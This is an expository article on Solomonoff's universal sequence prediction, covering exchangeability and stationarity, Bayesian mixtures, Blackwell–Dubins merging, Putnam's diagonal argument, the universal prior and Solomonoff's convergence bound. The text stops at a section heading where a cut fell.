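# Universal sequence prediction: convergence without exchangeability or stationarity

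## Predicting a sequence, and what symmetry assumptions contribute

Universal sequence prediction is the study of single methods that can learn to forecast any sequence whose source a computer could in principle simulate. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, founded the subject in 1964 by combining the theory of computation with Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster starts with degrees of belief and revises them as data arrive. He later proved that his predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones for every computable source. Unlike most guarantees in statistics, his theorem does not assume any symmetry in the data, such as that their order is irrelevant or that the source behaves the same way at all times.

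### The prediction problem

Symbols arrive one at a time, and 0s and 1s are enough to state the theory. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor, which has seen all the earlier ones, gives a probability for 0 and a probability for 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast classification and regression in this form by listing past cases with their labels, adding a new case, and predicting the new case's label as the next part of the sequence.

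The data come from a probability measure μ over infinite sequences. A single infinite sequence usually has probability zero, so we describe μ by the probability μ(x) that the infinite sequence starts with the finite sequence x. For these probabilities to be consistent, the empty sequence must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), because either a 0 or a 1 must follow x. A fair coin gives every sequence of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. Rathmanner and Hutter use an ordered deck of cards as the opposite extreme. Each card determines the next, so the source is deterministic and puts probability 1 on one sequence.

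The probability that symbol a follows x is μ(a | x) = μ(xa)/μ(x). Conversely, multiplying one-step predictions together gives the probability of a whole sequence, as in μ(011) = μ(0) · μ(1 | 0) · μ(1 | 01). A full set of one-step predictions therefore determines exactly one measure, so specifying a predictor is equivalent to specifying a measure. Fortini and Petrone (2024) build on this fact in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*.

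Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls a predictor reliable for μ if, with μ-probability 1, its probabilities for the next symbol converge to μ's own conditional probabilities, which can change from round to round. For a fair coin, a predictor that always gives probability one half meets this standard perfectly, even though anyone guessing the tosses will be wrong half the time. For a deterministic source, the probability it gives to the actual next symbol must converge to 1. A reliable predictor may still fail on some sequences, provided that μ gives the set of all such sequences probability zero.

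### Exchangeability and stationarity

A source is exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a finite sequence the same probability. Fortini and Petrone's example is an urn with balls of two colours. Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold one quarter or three quarters white balls, and balls are drawn with replacement, with 1 recorded for white. The sequences 110, 101 and 011 then all have probability 3/32. Each draw still gives information about the others, since the first ball is white with probability 1/2, but after one white ball the next is white with probability 5/8. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability describes what the observer knows. The urn's contents need not have been chosen at random; the observer doesn't know them and sees nothing to learn from the order of the draws.

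Stationarity is a weaker assumption than exchangeability. A source is stationary if the probability of a pattern does not depend on when the pattern occurs. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (Ryabko, 2019) describes this informally as the time index carrying no information. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary, as *Ergodic quasi-exchangeable stationary processes are isomorphic to Bernoulli processes* (2019) proves, but a stationary source need not be exchangeable. Take a source that starts with a fair coin toss and afterwards repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9. It is stationary, and the pattern 11, for example, has probability 0.45 at any two neighbouring positions. It is not exchangeable, because 0011 has probability 0.0405 while 0101, which reorders the same symbols, has probability 0.0005.

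Exchangeability and stationarity both make frequencies converge, so a forecaster can estimate them from past data. By Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden bias and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that bias. The share of 1s and the correct prediction for the next symbol converge to the same limit, so a forecaster can simply count. Laplace's rule does this by giving the next symbol probability (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 after n₁ 1s in n symbols. For a stationary source, the frequency of every finite word, such as 01 or 011010, converges, so a forecaster can count words. The limits may differ between runs, because a stationary source can be a mixture of several ergodic sources, whose frequencies converge to fixed constants. But each run comes from just one of these, so a forecaster with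 a single run loses nothing by assuming an ergodic source, as *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) notes. Ryabko emphasises that the frequencies may converge arbitrarily slowly, so stationarity alone gives no bound on the error after a given number of symbols.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) credits de Finetti's theorem with a solution to Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past. It adds that limiting frequencies need only stationarity to exist. The solution seems conditional, because someone who judges the order of the data irrelevant has already assumed that later symbols are like earlier ones.

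### A simple sequence with neither property

A deterministic source that produces alternating blocks of 1s and 0s, each twice as long as the one before (1, 00, 1111, 00000000, and so on), is neither exchangeable nor stationary. It is not exchangeable because swapping the first two symbols turns 10, which has probability 1 as an opening, into 01, which has probability 0. It is not stationary because the first symbol is always 1 and the second is always 0.

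The share of 1s never settles. It is exactly one third at the end of every block of 0s (1 in 3, 5 in 15, 21 in 63) and approaches two thirds at the ends of the blocks of 1s (5 in 7, 21 in 31, 85 in 127). The 1s stand at the positions whose binary numerals have an odd number of digits. Wenmackers (2024), in *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ*, uses these numbers as an example of a set without a natural density, since their share of the first n numbers has lower limit 1/3 and upper limit 2/3. If the blocks grow faster, the lower limit can be 0 and the upper limit 1. Ryabko also considers a class wider than the stationary sources, which requires only that word frequencies converge, but the doubling blocks fall outside that class too.

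Counting does badly here. One counting rule predicts whichever symbol has been in the majority so far and, on a tie, repeats the latest one. Each new block starts with the wrong symbol in the lead, and the rule errs until the new symbol has caught up, which takes about a third of the block. If its opening guess is right, it makes 21 errors in the first 63 rounds. The next 21 rounds are all errors, which brings the total to 42 in 84, or half. By the end of that block the error rate is back to about a third, and it keeps rising and falling this way in later blocks. Laplace's rule does no better, since its probability for a 1 drifts between about 1/3 and 2/3 while the true probability is always 0 or 1.

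Yet a one-line program predicts every symbol by printing 1 if the position's binary numeral has an odd number of digits and 0 otherwise. Even without knowing this program, a forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last symbol errs only when a new block begins, which happens 19 times in the first million rounds. If a forecaster grows ever surer of repetition, the error rate vanishes but the forecasts do not converge, because the forecaster is confidently wrong at the start of each of the infinitely many blocks.

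The share of 1s can fail to converge even when the source is random. Suppose the source produces a 1 with probability 0.9 in the 1-blocks and 0.1 in the 0-blocks. Someone who knows this can state the correct probability in every round, while the share of 1s swings between about 0.37 and 0.63. Lu (2026) proves in *One Probability, Two Roles* that whenever forecasts equal the source's true conditional probabilities, their errors average out to zero, even without independence, stationarity or exchangeability. Yet for some sources, the share of 1s has no limit, with probability one, even though the forecasts are correct in this sense. Symmetry makes frequencies converge, but forecasts can be correct without it. Lu's result assumes the correct forecasts are given, whereas a predictor facing an unknown source has to find them.

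### Learning by weighting candidates

The Bayesian way is to list candidate sources and let the data shift weight among them. Give each candidate ν a positive starting weight w(ν), with weights that sum to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

and it predicts by the same division as any other measure, ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa)/ξ(x). After the data x the weight of ν becomes w(ν) ν(x)/ξ(x). A candidate therefore gains weight when it gave the observed symbols more probability than the mixture did. The mixture's next prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions under the current weights, and no step requires the predictor to decide which candidate is true.

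A mixture of two candidates illustrates this. One is a fair coin with weight 0.99, and the other is the doubling-blocks source with weight 0.01, which generates the data. Each symbol has probability 1 under the doubling-blocks source and 1/2 under the coin, so every round doubles the odds in favour of the doubling-blocks source. The table shows how well the mixture predicts at the starts of successive blocks, the rounds on which counting does worst.

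| Symbols seen | Next symbol | Weight on the blocks | Mixture's probability for the next symbol | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.510 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.537 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.564 | 0.782 | 0.333 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.353 |
| 31 | 0 | above 0.9999999 | above 0.9999999 | 0.333 |

If the data come from the coin instead, the weight of the blocks falls to zero at the first symbol that breaks the block pattern, which on average is the second toss. From then on, the mixture's predictions match the coin's probabilities exactly.

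Laplace's rule is also a Bayesian mixture. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, derives it by spreading the starting weight evenly over all coin biases, with an integral in place of the sum. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable source of 0s and 1s is a mixture of coins. Assuming exchangeability therefore means choosing coins as the candidates, and Laplace's rule fails on the doubling blocks because no coin behaves like them.

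Any short list of candidates has the same weakness, because it can omit the true source. Suppose the true source is the doubling blocks with a single symbol flipped at position 10. The two-candidate mixture rules out the doubling blocks at that position and treats all later symbols as coin tosses, although they all follow the pattern. The list has to contain the true source, so a forecaster who knows little about the source needs a very long list.

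### Computable sources and their complexity

Computability offers one. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape, that may run for ever without finishing. A universal machine can run every other Turing machine when given its description. A measure μ is computable if some program, given a finite sequence x and a desired precision, returns μ(x) to that precision. The fair coin, the urn, the repeating source and the doubling blocks, noisy or not, are all computable, but a coin whose bias has digits that no program can generate is not. Because programs are finite strings, there are only countably many computable measures, and a mixture can give every one of them a positive weight. No program can compute that mixture, so Solomonoff's universal prior has only a weaker property, computability from below. A function is computable from below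 if a program can print rising lower bounds that approach its value, without ever indicating how close they are.

A natural way to set the weights is by simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x. The first million symbols of the doubling blocks have very low complexity, because a program needs only the one-line rule and the number one million, which takes about 29 bits plus a constant by a bound in Hutter's paper. A million tosses of a fair coin almost always have high complexity, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one outcome in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the outcome itself. The complexity of a source, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, so the fair coin is as simple a source as the blocks, however complex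 its tosses are.

K is not computable, because a search can find shorter and shorter programs for x but in general cannot show that no shorter one exists. K also depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant, since a fixed translation program converts descriptions for one machine into descriptions for another. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Hutter regards a constant of 100 bits as reasonable, perhaps even 2³⁰, but not 2⁵⁰⁰. Sterkenburg objects that for any single sequence the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large.

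The usual definition of K also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−K(μ)) then sum to at most 1 over all computable sources, so they can serve as starting weights. A source that takes 100 bits to describe begins with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If it is deterministic and is the true source, each symbol doubles its odds against the fair coin, so its weight equals the coin's within about a hundred rounds.

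In a single run, every complete history occurs exactly once, so a forecaster can estimate the probability of what comes next only by treating some earlier moments as comparable with the present one. Exchangeability and stationarity are assumptions about which moments are comparable. For a source that may have neither property, Solomonoff proposed assuming only that it is computable, so that a mixture over all computable sources gives it some positive weight from the start.

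## Merging of opinions, Putnam's diagonal argument and the universal prior (1962 to 1971)

In 1962, two years before Solomonoff published his theory, the American Bayesian statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that a mixture that puts positive weight on the true source cannot keep making bad forecasts. Their theorem, which does not involve computers, gives a condition under which two forecasters who watch the same sequence but start from different beliefs end up making similar forecasts. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) traces the idea to de Finetti, who in 1937 assumed that both forecasters regard the data as exchangeable. Blackwell and Dubins did not need that assumption.

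### When forecasts merge

Let P and Q be the two forecasters' probability measures over infinite sequences. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The events include ones that no finite amount of data can settle, such as the share of 1s converging to one half. After the symbols x₁…xₙ, the disagreement between the forecasters is

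dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|,

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all events A about the future. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ converges to 0 with Q-probability 1.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, describe two ways to read the theorem. If Q is another person's opinion, the theorem is about consensus. More exactly, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out, it is about the belief of Q's holder that the two sets of forecasts will converge. If Q is the source of the data, the theorem is about accuracy, which is the reading required for universal prediction. The guarantee is one-sided in either case. For example, the earlier mixture gave weight 0.99 to a fair coin and 0.01 to the doubling blocks. Someone certain of the doubling blocks is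 also certain that the mixture's forecasts will converge to their own, but someone who holds the mixture expects the block pattern to break within a few symbols.

The standard proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* works through, follows the likelihood ratio

Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ),

which is large when Q has predicted the data better than P. If P generates the data, this ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. To see why, write x for the data so far. The next symbol is a with probability P(xa)/P(x), and it moves the ratio to Q(xa)/P(xa). The expected new ratio is therefore the sum of Q(xa)/P(x) over the possible symbols, which is Q(x)/P(x) again.

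By a theorem of the probabilist Joseph Doob, a martingale that never becomes negative converges to a finite limit, here Z, with probability 1. Absolute continuity carries this convergence over from P to Q. It also guarantees that Z converts the probabilities of one forecaster into those of the other, in the sense that Q(A) is the P-average of Z over the event A. It follows that Z is positive with Q-probability 1, since averaging Z over the event Z = 0 gives zero. The same conversion, applied after n symbols, turns the disagreement into a formula:

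dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁…xₙ ] / (2Zₙ).

The numerator is the distance between the ratio and its limit, averaged under P, and it goes to 0 because the ratio converges. (This step needs more care when Z has no upper bound, so QuantEcon cuts Z off at a high value and treats the remainder separately.) The denominator converges to a positive number, so dₙ goes to 0.

This proof requires only that P and Q be probability measures that satisfy absolute continuity, and they can be as irregular as the doubling blocks. It never compares one position in the sequence with another or reorders the symbols.

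A Bayesian mixture satisfies the condition automatically. If the mixture ξ gives a candidate ν weight w, then ξ(x) is at least w · ν(x) for every x, so the ratio of ν to ξ never exceeds 1/w. In the coin-and-blocks example, this ratio rises from 1 towards 100 as the blocks continue. The disagreement dₙ equals the weight still on the coin and falls below 0.01 within 15 symbols.

### How demanding the condition is

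Absolute continuity requires only that one forecaster not rule out anything the other thinks possible, but Miller and Sanchirico (1996) argue in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that this is a much stronger condition than it looks. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the data are tosses of a fair coin, while another is sure that the coin gives a 1 with probability 0.6. Both give every finite sequence a positive probability, but neither ever changes a forecast, so their forecasts never merge. Absolute continuity fails here because the 0.6 forecaster is certain that the share of 1s will converge to 0.6, an event to which the fair-coin forecaster gives probability zero.

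Miller and Sanchirico use bets to turn such cases into a second proof of the theorem. Suppose the fair-coin forecaster pays the 0.6 forecaster 9 dollars for every 1 and receives 11 dollars for every 0. Both expect to gain a dollar a toss, since (11 − 9)/2 = 1 for the fair-coin forecaster and 0.6 · 9 − 0.4 · 11 = 1 for the other. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning on average in the long run. Any two forecasters whose probabilities for some event differ by at least a fixed amount can make a bet of this kind. If Q gives positive probability to infinitely many such disagreements, it also gives positive probability to an endless series of bets that the holder of Q wins on average. P gives that outcome probability zero, which contradicts absolute continuity.

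On this view, a fair-coin forecaster is open-minded about every finite sequence but extremely opinionated about infinite ones. We cannot weaken the absolute continuity condition much. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if P gives every finite sequence positive probability and merges with Q in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Two forecasters can meet the condition by both putting positive weight on everything in a shared countable list. Miller and Sanchirico reply that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to explain why the forecasters share that list and not another. Solomonoff used computability to choose the list. This does not fully answer the objection, but it replaces an arbitrary agreement with a general restriction that one can argue about.

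### Strong and weak merging

Convergence of dₙ to 0 is strong merging, since it covers all future events at once, including infinitely distant ones. Economists who studied learning in repeated games needed less. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, extended Blackwell and Dubins's work to several kinds of merging. In weak merging, only the probabilities for the next symbol have to become close:

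|P(a | x₁…xₙ) − Q(a | x₁…xₙ)| → 0 for each symbol a.

Strong merging implies weak merging, because dₙ covers events about the next symbol. In an infinitely repeated game, players whose beliefs merge with actual play come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Noguchi (2015) notes that weak merging is enough for this and that later work has mostly focused on it. Sterkenburg's standard of reliability, from the previous section, is weak merging with the true source in place of Q.

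Laplace's rule can merge weakly with the true distribution without merging with it in the stronger sense. If the data are tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, the rule's probability for a 1 converges to 0.65, so it merges weakly with the coin. But the rule spreads its weight over a continuum of biases and gives each single bias weight zero. At every stage, it therefore gives probability zero to the event that the share of 1s converges to exactly 0.65. This event has probability one under the coin, so dₙ stays at 1.

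Two learners can also take much longer to merge strongly than weakly. QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who initially give a 1 probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89, then watch tosses of the same coin, which produces a 1 with probability 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but dₙ is still 0.23. A mixture over a countable list gives each candidate its own positive weight, so it merges strongly with every candidate and avoids the failure of Laplace's rule.

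### Putnam's diagonal argument

By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, a mixture over all computable measures predicts every computable source. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument which implies that no program can compute such a mixture. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam proposed that an adequate rule should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. He then proved that no rule can meet both conditions.

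Putnam's own proof was rather involved, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. It starts from an arbitrary computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Begin with the empty sequence.
2. Run the predictor on the sequence so far to get its probability that the next symbol is a 1.
3. If that probability is at most one half, add a 1 to the sequence. Otherwise add a 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

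A program can carry out these steps, so the resulting infinite sequence is computable. But the predictor never assigns the actual next symbol a probability above one half, so these probabilities cannot converge to 1, which a deterministic source would require. The argument still works if the program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities. If the error is at most 0.1, the actual next symbol never gets a probability above 0.6.

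The steps produce 10101010… when applied to Laplace's rule, which assigns the symbols that occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. We could fix this failure by mixing Laplace's rule with a candidate that predicts alternation. But the mixture would still be computable, so the same steps would produce another computable sequence on which it fails.

For the same reason, no program can list all the computable measures and only those. If one could, a second program could compute a mixture over the list, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, to any desired precision by adding up enough terms. That mixture would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, and Putnam showed that no such predictor exists. The obstacle is that no program can determine in general whether another program will always produce an answer.

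How damaging Putnam's argument is depends on what we require of a universal predictor. Sterkenburg distinguishes reliability, which requires the predictor to succeed whenever the source is computable, from optimality, which requires it to do about as well as any prediction method people could use. The mixture over computable measures is reliable, even though no program computes it. But reliability covers every case only if nature is computable, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature need not share statisticians' computability restrictions. Optimality avoids this assumption by restricting the competing methods to algorithms. Putnam's argument seems more damaging to optimality, because the mixture that matches every algorithm is not an algorithm, so people could not use it.

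### A universal machine with random input

Solomonoff's 1964 paper made several proposals. One was the mixture over computable measures, which he noted was not computable. Another began with a universal machine whose input is random. His presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the missing framework in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 dissertation.

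The construction uses a monotone machine, which reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits one at a time, without ever erasing any. Let fair coin flips supply the input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine of this kind produces an output that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum runs over the minimal programs for x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A minimal program is an input that makes the machine print x, possibly followed by more output, when no shorter beginning of that input does. The probability that the flips begin with p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), and since no minimal program is the beginning of another, these probabilities can be added. A 20-bit program that prints an endless pattern contributes about one in a million to the probability of every finite beginning of that pattern. A fair coin gives the pattern's first thousand symbols a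 probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

A toy machine, far from universal, illustrates this. If the first flip is 0, the machine copies all later flips to its output. If the flips begin with 10, it prints 101010… forever. If they begin with 11, it prints a single 1 and then keeps running without printing more. The output begins with 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, where each kind of input contributes 1/4. It begins with 10 with probability 3/8 and with 11 with probability 1/8. On alternating data, the machine's probability for the correct next symbol is 5/6 after two symbols and above 0.999 after ten.

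### Why semimeasures are needed

In the toy example, 10 and 11 together have probability 1/2, although their common beginning, 1, has probability 3/4. The missing quarter belongs to the inputs on which the machine falls silent after one symbol. A semimeasure allows such gaps. It satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

and gives the empty sequence a probability of at most 1, whereas a measure needs equality in both places. M is a semimeasure and not a measure, because some programs for a universal machine print x and then nothing more.

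Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, since symbols within the sequence could represent an ending. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity, and a short argument in Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003) helps to explain why. Suppose a measure is computable from below. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1, so subtracting the rising lower bounds for every sequence other than x from 1 gives a falling upper bound for x. The upper and lower bounds converge to the probability of x, so the measure is fully computable. Relaxing computability to computability from below therefore adds no new proper measures to the class that Putnam's argument rules out. In a semimeasure, the total may fall short of 1 by an unknown amount, so lower bounds no longer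 yield upper ones.

### The mixture form and dominance

Levin showed that a program can list all the semimeasures computable from below, possibly with repetitions. These are exactly the semimeasures that monotone machines define when given random input, so the program only has to list the machines. To list the computable measures, it would also have to exclude the machines that stop producing output, which no program can do.

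With the list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … in hand, we can form the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w(νᵢ) νᵢ(x),

for instance with weights 2^(−K(νᵢ)), where K(νᵢ) is the complexity of the number i. This mixture is itself a semimeasure, because each of its terms satisfies the inequality above. It is also computable from below. A program can run all the machines in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add up the lower bounds it has found so far. The weights cause no difficulty, since finding a shorter description only raises 2^(−K). The mixture therefore appears somewhere on the very list from which we built it.

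Dominance follows in one line. All terms of the sum are non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) for every finite sequence x.

The factor w(ν) does not depend on x. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, ξ gives every finite sequence, however long, at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times its true probability. The class of semimeasures computable from below thus contains a member that dominates all the others.

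The coin-flip construction also gives a mixture. A universal machine reads a description of some machine, then simulates that machine on the remaining flips. A description of ℓ bits appears at the start of the flips with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M is a mixture in which each machine's semimeasure has weight 2^(−ℓ). The toy machine also gives a mixture, with weight 1/2 on a fair coin, 1/4 on the alternating source, and 1/4 on a semimeasure that stops after a single 1. Sterkenburg reports a stronger result, that varying the universal machine in the coin-flip construction yields exactly the same collection of universal priors as varying the computable weights in the other construction.

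Hutter reads the coin-flip form as a formal version of Occam's razor. Every program that fits the data contributes to M, but shorter programs contribute more. Sterkenburg objects that replacing the fair coin with a biased one yields the same collection of priors, although a program's contribution then no longer depends on its length alone. In his view dominance explains why universal priors predict well, and simplicity adds nothing clear to that explanation. He seems right about eventual convergence, since any positive weight on the true source is enough for it. With limited data the size of that weight matters, so a preference for simple sources can help if the true source is simple.

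### How the universal prior escapes, and what it costs

To apply Putnam's steps to M, we must decide in step 2 whether M(x1)/M(x) is above one half. A program can produce rising lower bounds for M(x1) and M(x), but the ratio of these bounds may move up or down as they improve, so the program cannot in general tell whether the true ratio is above one half. The four steps still define an infinite sequence on which M fails, but no program can generate it. M does predict every sequence that the steps produce from a computable predictor, such as the alternating sequence that defeats Laplace's rule, because all of those sequences are computable.

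Computability theory had already avoided a diagonal contradiction in a similar way. If a program could list all functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that computers can calculate for every input, then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable for every input but would differ from every function on the list, so no program can list them all. A complete list does exist if we include programs that may run forever on some inputs. This causes no contradiction because fₙ(n) may have no value, and then g(n) has none either.

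The escape is only partial, since the predictions M(a | x) are harder to compute than M itself. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that they are not even computable from below, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If a program could print rising lower bounds for these predictions, we could use it to build a computable sequence that M fails to learn, which is impossible because M learns every computable sequence. We add 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability that the next symbol is a 1 exceeds one half, then add a 0, and repeat. The bound always exceeds one half eventually, because any finite beginning followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence, which M learns. The sequence we build is also computable, but M gives a 1 more than half the probability just before each of its infinitely many 0s.

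The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can print guesses that converge to the right value, but it can never bound the error of the current guess. Researchers dispute whether useful approximations are possible. We also cannot repeat Levin's manoeuvre one level up, because no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures (Hutter 2003).

Sterkenburg asks what the construction has gained if its predictions are incomputable anyway. The plain mixture over computable measures is just as reliable, it is a proper measure, and it rests on the more natural assumption that the source is computable. Hutter says that the mixture's membership in its own class is not important in itself for prediction. He cares about how computable the mixture is, and here M does have an advantage. If the weights of the plain mixture are scaled to sum to 1, it is a measure,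 so it could be computable from below only if it were fully computable, which Putnam's argument rules out. By contrast, a program can print ever better lower bounds on M(x).

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply to M directly, because M is not a measure. Solomonoff normalised M by rescaling its two predictions at each step so that they sum to 1. The result is a measure that still dominates every computable measure, so by the 1962 theorem it merges strongly with each of them. However, it is only limit-computable. In 1978 he published a proof for M itself, with a finite bound on the expected sum of its squared errors.

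## The convergence theorem and its error bounds (1978 to 2005)

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem sets a finite limit on the total error in M's probabilities over an endless sequence. In the form that Hutter later gave it, every computable source μ satisfies

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + c.

In each round t, we square the gap between M's probability and the true one for each symbol a, then add the squares. E averages over histories, weighting each by its μ-probability, and the first sum runs over all rounds. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into natural logarithms. The constant c depends on the universal machine but not on μ or the data. It disappears for the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)), so the calculations below omit it. For a source with a complexity of 200 bits, the bound is about 139. If M's probability for a 1 stayed 0.01 away from the true value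 forever, the sum would be infinite, so this happens with probability zero.

Solomonoff's version, for binary sequences, bounds the total by ½ K(μ) ln 2 because he counted only the gap in the probability of a 0. If the probabilities in each forecast sum to 1, the gap for a 1 is as large as the gap for a 0, so counting both doubles the total. M's probabilities can sum to less than 1, so the two gaps can differ, but the halved bound still holds for each symbol separately. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff's bound was the first error estimate for his method.

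Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) stress in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that the theorem requires the entire sequence to come from a computable source. If every second symbol copies the one before it and the others are arbitrary, half the sequence is easy to predict, but the theorem does not cover this case.

### The proof

Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives a simplified proof for any finite alphabet. It has four steps.

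**Dominance limits the total.** Let w be the weight of μ in the mixture, so that M(x) ≥ w μ(x) for every finite sequence x. Dividing and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w), which equals K(μ) ln 2. Since this holds for every sequence of length n, it also holds on average:

Rₙ = E[ ln( μ(x₁…xₙ)/M(x₁…xₙ) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w).

Rₙ is the relative entropy of μ and M over the first n symbols, a standard measure of how much worse M predicts the data than μ does. The right-hand side does not contain n, so the same bound on Rₙ holds for sequences of any length.

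**The chain rule splits the total into rounds.** The logarithm turns the product of one-step predictions into a sum. Therefore Rₙ = E[r₁] + … + E[rₙ], where

rₜ = Σₐ μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ln( μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁)/M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

is the relative entropy of the two forecasts for round t. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecasts agree.

**Each term limits a squared gap.** Suppose that in some round μ gives a 1 probability y and M gives it probability z. Then

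2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

With y = 0.9 and z = 0.5, for example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side about 0.368. The inequality holds in general because both sides are zero at z = y, and the right side grows at least as fast as the left as z moves away from y. The left side grows at the rate 4|z − y| and the right side at the rate |z − y|/(z(1 − z)), where z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4. If M's two probabilities sum to less than 1, its probability for a 0 is below 1 − z, which makes rₜ larger. The squared gap for one symbol is therefore at most rₜ/2, which gives Solomonoff's factor of 1/2, and the two squared gaps together contribute at most rₜ.

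For larger alphabets, Hutter divides the symbols into those whose probability M overestimates and those whose probability it underestimates, and treats each group as a single symbol. Merging symbols cannot increase the relative entropy, and the squared differences between the original symbols' true and predicted probabilities sum to at most 2(y − z)², so the binary inequality covers this case too.

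**A finite sum implies convergence.** The expected sum of squared gaps over infinitely many rounds is at most ln(1/w). A non-negative random quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the squared gaps along the observed sequence have a finite sum with μ-probability 1. The terms of an infinite series with a finite sum go to zero, so M's probabilities converge to those of μ.

A convergence proof for exchangeable or stationary data would use symmetry. For instance, to show that Laplace's rule learns the bias of a coin, we use the law of large numbers, which makes the share of 1s in past rounds a good estimate for the next round because all rounds are alike. The proof above, like that of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, doesn't rely on comparing rounds. It uses dominance instead of symmetry. Dominance limits the ratio μ(x)/M(x) for the entire history at once, so the terms rₜ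 have a finite sum even though they may rise and fall in any order and the true probabilities may change in every round, as they do in the noisy doubling blocks.

A single M can converge to sources that contradict one another because different sources typically produce different histories, and M's forecasts depend on the history.

### How much the weights matter

The bound depends on the weight w of μ only through ln(1/w), so it grows slowly as the weight shrinks. Reducing the weight from 2⁻²⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ raises the bound from 139 to 693. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that another set of weights can improve the bound by at most a constant if a short program can compute those weights or approximate them from below. The constant depends on the universal machine, as K does.

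A finite limit is less of an advantage over ordinary statistics than it appears. The total relative entropy of Laplace's rule has no limit, but it grows only like ½ ln n. On a fair coin, the total exceeds 13.9, the limit for a source with a complexity of 20 bits, only after more than a trillion tosses.

M is also never much worse than Laplace's rule. For this or any other computable predictor ρ, dominance gives M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x) up to a constant factor, so M's total relative entropy exceeds ρ's by at most K(ρ) ln 2 plus a constant. Hutter points out that this bound holds for every source μ, computable or not, because μ cancels out of the comparison.

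### Counting wrong predictions

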